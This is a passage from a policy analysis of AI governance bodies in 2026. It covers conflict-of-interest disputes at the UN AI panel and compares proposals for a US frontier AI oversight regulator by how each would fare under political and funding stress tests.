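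Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also points out that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel. They left its leaders to write them, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments had not wanted the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, because UN bodies compete for money and mandates. But that office's head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN bodies.

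### The dispute over the UN panel's interests

Concerns about the members' interests began well before September 2026. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members worked mainly for large US technology companies. In July, Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for naming its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without stating the amounts or conditions, and for publishing no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. One of them, Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres had told the members that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would support their independence.

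On September 25, the British newspaper Byline Times reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the UN's acknowledgment, so that claim needs some caution. Acknowledging that members have competing interests would also differ from admitting that those interests changed a finding.

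Such ties do exist. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the co-chair Yoshua Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. LawZero's first donors included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

A shared donor is a much weaker tie than a salary or shareholding. These two donors are known for funding work on the dangers of AI, so any bias might lead the panel to exaggerate the risks rather than excuse the companies. Tucker and colleagues noted that the preliminary report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members, and said readers could not tell whether this reflected the evidence or the panel's composition. The findings give little sign of industry capture. Four days before the Byline Times article, the panel had criticised the training of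 AI agents and the safeguards around them.

The panel could have avoided much of this dispute by publishing its members' interests at the start. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel has a committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer public declarations and also want rules on recusal. The panel has 40 members, so someone with a tie to a company could easily sit out drafting a brief about that company.

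### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is its second full edition. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the contributors come from universities, think tanks and testing organisations such as Apollo Research. Like the UN panel, the project summarises research and has no power over developers. It has produced short updates between editions, which help it keep up with the technology better than an annual report could.

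The project has no treaty or statute behind it and depends heavily on British support and on Bengio, who promised in February 2026 to continue supporting such work, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026). The overlap with the UN panel provides some insurance if either loses its funding. But agreement between the two does not amount to two independent opinions, since the same scientist helps lead both.

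### The five stress tests applied

In the table, "happened" marks an event that has already taken place, and "judgement" marks an estimate of how the body would cope.

| Test | US centre | UK institute | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New governing majority | Happened: survived the 2025 change of president under a new name, but later stopped publishing | Happened: survived the 2024 change of government with a narrower focus | Judgement: fairly safe, because only new EU legislation can abolish it | Judgement: fairly safe, because no single election changes the Assembly |
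| Funder's withdrawal | Judgement: very exposed, with a small budget and no statute | Judgement: exposed, because ministers could cut it without a new law | Judgement: the panel is cheap, but cuts to the AI Office would leave its advice unused | Judgement: exposed, with a few voluntary donors and a hostile United States |
| Hostile appointer | Happened: lost two directors in 2026, though the motives are unclear. Judgement: no protection | Judgement: little protection beyond ordinary civil service rules | Judgement: the Commission could replace all 60 members in 2028 | Happened: the US opposed the appointments and lost. Judgement: all terms end together in 2029, which is a risk |
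| Unwelcome finding | Happened: public reports stopped, so outsiders cannot tell | Happened: published failures in developers' safeguards. Judgement: a finding against its own ministers would be harder | Happened: helped to question two developers. Judgement: the first alert will be the real test | Happened: published a critical brief on the OpenAI incident. Judgement: criticism of a donor government would be harder |
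| Technology outgrows the mandate | Judgement: easy to redirect, but also easy to distract | Happened: ministers changed its focus in 2025 without a new law | Judgement: alerts can cover new risks, but the panel's powers concern models more than the agents built from them | Happened: turned to AI agents within months. Judgement: military AI remains outside its mandate |

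## Testing the proposals for a US frontier AI oversight body

Between June and October 2026, AI companies, campaigners and members of Congress proposed competing plans for something stronger than the current US testing centre. The plans differ mainly on who would pay and choose the testers, whether anyone could block a model, and what would happen to the state laws that already cover the same companies.

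### What state law already requires

Three states now regulate frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newer laws.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
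| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two | Yearly from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's plan for finding and managing severe risks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, points out that state laws do not guarantee that the plan is adequate. A company could publish a weak plan and follow it. A federal body could add minimum standards, government testing and perhaps a power to stop a release. But Congress might also preempt (override) the state laws.

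### A standards body that the industry pays for

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as frontier, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public.

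At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, which roughly suits the pace of progress that METR measures. It would eventually write questions that developers never see.

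Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board, who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or whether the results would be public. He wants developers to fix critical faults found after release, but says nothing about reviewing models that a company uses only internally. He also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, a large power that he does not define.

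His model, FINRA, has much firmer authority than a voluntary scheme. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that it is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. FINRA's board has more representatives of the public than of the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

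In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. A private AI body might likewise need a federal agency to confirm each refusal before it took effect.

### FINRA's record

The best evidence in FINRA's favour is how much it inspects. In 2011 the SEC and FINRA together examined more than half of all brokerage firms, while the SEC examined about 8% of investment advisers, who have no self-regulatory organisation. Industry fees paid for FINRA's share of that work, so it didn't need funding from Congress.

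FINRA missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Its own 2009 review found that it had not properly followed up credible warnings, received from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, about Allen Stanford, whose bank sold fraudulent certificates of deposit. Bernard Madoff ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect, although it did inspect the brokerage at the same company. The SEC had that authority and also missed the fraud, so the failure cannot be blamed entirely on self-regulation. Still, an AI oversight body that sees only models submitted for release could similarly miss problems in a developer's other models.

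Critics also think FINRA is lenient with individuals. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found another in the industry. The figures come from FINRA's public register, and it counts in FINRA's favour that outsiders can use its data to criticise it.

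The comparison with AI is weakest on funding. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can anger any one of them without putting its budget at risk. A frontier AI body would have about five large companies paying for it, and each could threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn of "composition drift" on FINRA's board, where public members can gradually acquire interests that conflict with the public's priorities.

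### Who could stop a model

Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews, but Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that from its first day can block releases, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, the government would block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

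Anthropic's detailed version is looser than the comparison suggests. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a report at least every six months on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The reports would cover internal models if these were substantially riskier than the public ones. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review.

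A government agency could then act if a report or review was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the report or review found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists optional safeguards against overreach, one of which would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If Congress adopted it and a qualified evaluator saw no significant danger in a model, the agency could not stop the model even if its own staff disagreed.

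Aviation's record supports certification but also shows how it can fail. Fatal airliner crashes have become very rare in the United States. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made a flight-control system more powerful, and some of the responsible FAA staff did not learn of the change. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. As in Jesse Gelsinger's trial, the reviewers had approved something that later changed without their knowledge.

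In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that they would not need a licence and that the government would have to prove the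 risk to a court.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In June, the Commerce Department disabled two of Anthropic's models without having to meet the legal test the draft would set. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft only put the framework's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wants. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply and objects that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

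The June framework already included the option of going through the courts, so the draft was not a complete reversal. The word "imminent" is the larger problem, because the government can seldom show that harm is imminent before a model is released, which is when blocking it would do the most good. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, proposes making the existing centre permanent and, once it has enough staff, requiring it to evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes, but nobody would have a veto. The developer would decide what to do and would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

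Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, accepts that this avoids having a single government censor, but calls the deadline rule "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". The rule would bind developers least when the centre was busiest, and a hostile government could easily end testing by cutting staff. Khan suggests a short extension instead.

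ARI's proposal would give the government the most power. A regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's framework. Examiners would check each company continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks, and would also check the models the company uses internally. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or use of a model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court could uphold it only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also wants each developer's framework to state in advance when work must stop, so that emergency orders are rarely needed.

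### Who would pay and choose the testers

The October draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This stops the crudest kind of bribery, but a company could still hire whichever evaluator has been most lenient with others. An evaluator with five possible customers cannot lose many of them and stay in business.

Anthropic's own June framework calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests remedies, including a common industry fund and random assignment of highly rated evaluators. ARI goes further and would have government examiners do all the examinations at first. Private evaluators would join only after an official had certified that enough good ones existed, and the government would always keep a share of the examinations. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would cap how much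 of an evaluator's income could come from one developer.

Khan questions whether private evaluators are necessary. Governments usually accredit them when officials have too much work, but officials may be able to evaluate roughly five frontier developers themselves. Government testers could also use classified information more easily. However, the number of models and updates could grow beyond what one agency can handle, which is why ARI plans for private help.

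Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts with different funding:

- Standards, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would receive no industry money.
- Industry would pay for shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds AI benchmarks.
- Institutions that serve the public would carry out the evaluations. The defence research organisation RAND might work with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

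Each company would commit both money and model access for several years in a single agreement, so it could not quietly withdraw either one. This plan deals with industry funding better than the others, because the companies would pay for the tools without deciding what counts as safe. But the neutral funding has no identified source, and none of the plan's three parts could stop a release. Developers might also influence the results through the shared software, since evaluators tend to measure what their tools make easy to measure.

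### Congress and the White House in 2026

Members of Congress wrote several bills of their own. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Under the draft, states could still regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The limit would last three years, and a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Khan estimates that the draft implied about $100 million a year for the testing centre, ten times its present budget. Hashim considers the two members' FRONTIER Act much stronger than Anthropic's October draft.

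Two narrower bills would give powers to existing departments. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to run an evaluation programme, which Hawley called "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

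In September a group of senators that included the Republican leader, John Thune, seemed closest to a deal. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The plan would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In a letter published by ARI (2026), more than a dozen groups asked senators for binding government standards that states would be free to exceed. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

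The administration's plan changed several times. In June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), officials then began negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies. Meanwhile, OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request but called the intervention excessive, as Anthropic had after the June export controls.

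In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, says the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan but Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled how to fund the regulator or what it would test. Hassabis hoped to have a body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

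Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled in August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In September Trump chose the voluntary pact instead and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. No new body had been created by early December.

This may change because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that House Democrats were planning, before the election, a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena companies. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong legislation is now much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override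 a veto.

### The designs under the five stress tests

The table assumes that Congress or the companies adopt each plan as written. The words in brackets name the historical case behind each verdict.

| Design | New governing majority | Funder's withdrawal | Hostile appointer | Unwelcome finding | Technology outgrows the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Weak until a law backs it (bioethics councils) | Weak while voluntary, fair once fees are compulsory (British fertility authority) | Silent on who appoints the board (vaccine committee) | Silent on publication (US testing centre) | Good on new tests, poor on internal use (Madoff) |
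| Anthropic's June framework | Fair: companies need a review by law (UK drugs council) | Good with a common fund (Nuffield Council) | Fair: evaluators are outside government, but the agency can do nothing (FDA committees) | Good: evaluators publish (UK AI institute) | Good: yearly review of who is covered (cloned embryos) |
| Anthropic's October draft | Fair, for the same reason (UK drugs council) | Fair: each company pays its own evaluator (trial monitoring committees) | Weak: only the government can go to court (FDA committees) | Weak: urgent findings go to one department (biosecurity board) | Weak: only three sources of harm count (cloned embryos) |
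| OpenAI's blueprint | Weak: releases continue if the centre withers (RAC) | Weak: yearly funding from Congress (Office of Technology Assessment) | Weak: the director answers to a minister (US testing centre) | Fair: developers must publish their response (1974 human subjects commission) | Fair: the centre can revise its methods (NIH guidelines) |
| ARI's blueprint | Fair: examinations are compulsory, but the law expires after nine years (forensic science commission) | Fair: a secure fund for private evaluators, but no stated source for examiners' pay (Office of Technology Assessment) | Weak: the president can dismiss the officials (*Trump v. Slaughter*) | Fair: test results are public, most research filings are not (pathogen reviews) | Good at adding risks, slow to drop them (RAC) |
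| Nguyen and colleagues' split | Fair: it uses existing institutions (British POST) | Good on company money, silent on neutral money (German five-year contract) | Good: the president appoints none of the evaluators (Nuffield Council) | Good: public ratings from the start (bird flu papers) | Good: it certifies developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead of single models (trial monitoring committees) |

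The House draft would share many of OpenAI's verdicts, because it also relies on the existing centre and on money from Congress.

The plans are most vulnerable when the official who makes appointments does nothing. Most of their safeguards are meant to stop the government from overreaching, by sending its orders to court or limiting its reasons for acting. But a court can rarely force an agency to issue an order, although it can cancel one within days. Barring developers from releasing a system until the examiners finish testing it would be a stronger protection. Congress would then have to decide what happens if the government deliberately leaves the examiners' posts empty. It could let a second, already accredited evaluator finish the work, which would avoid both automatic permission and an indefinite ban.

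ARI's nine-year limit is a reasonable compromise. It forces Congress to check whether the regime still works, and GAO would review each part before the deadline. But GAO has its own political troubles, and a future Congress could end the whole regime just by failing to agree. An automatic one-year extension if Congress had not voted would reduce the risk of a lapse.

### Industry money, political control and poor measurements

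The best argument for industry funding is speed. Khan thinks a public body with $100 million a year would be limited mainly by the cost of experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, rather than by the cost of computing. An industry body could offer competitive salaries within months, while Congress might take years to pass a law and then underfund the public body. FINRA's inspection figures support this argument.

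It justifies taking the companies' money but not letting them control it. If five developers shared a $100 million levy equally, each would pay $20 million, at most 4% of annual revenue for a company above the states' $500 million threshold. A law could require that payment and send it through a fund like ARI's. Until Congress acts, a voluntary body with multi-year contracts would be better than a centre with $10 million, as long as the contracts guaranteed publication.

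People who distrust a new agency also have a strong case. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter* any new AI regulator would answer to the president. Gadinis, a law professor, prefers the way international accounting standards are set. The accounting profession started the project in 1973. In 2001 the standards board became separate from the industry that funded it, with full-time members who gave up their firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

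Such boards are still open to political pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress told the head of the American accounting board to relax its rules on how banks valued their assets, and the board did so within weeks. Standards also need an enforcer, which in the United States would probably be an agency under the president. But politics can influence AI releases even without a regulator. According to ARI, the administration already regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. A law with published criteria and quick access to a court would give the president less discretion than the current arrangement does.

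A law could lock in poor measurements, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Amodei says rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless duties while missing the worst dangers. But a law can set duties to give access, report incidents and publish results while leaving the tests to a body that can revise them as easily as NIH revised its recombinant DNA guidelines. Khan adds that binding rules should change only after public notice and comment, which takes longer but makes it harder for companies to rewrite them quietly.

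Measurement is still immature, which is another reason to keep the state laws for now. OpenAI proposes that federal law preempt state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the centre had working methods, the state rules would disappear before their replacement could work. Anthropic's June framework would allow preemption only in return for a federal law at least as strong as its own proposals. ARI's version is easier to apply, because meeting a federal duty would satisfy a state one only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Under that test, California's reporting rules would stay in force until a federal body could match them.
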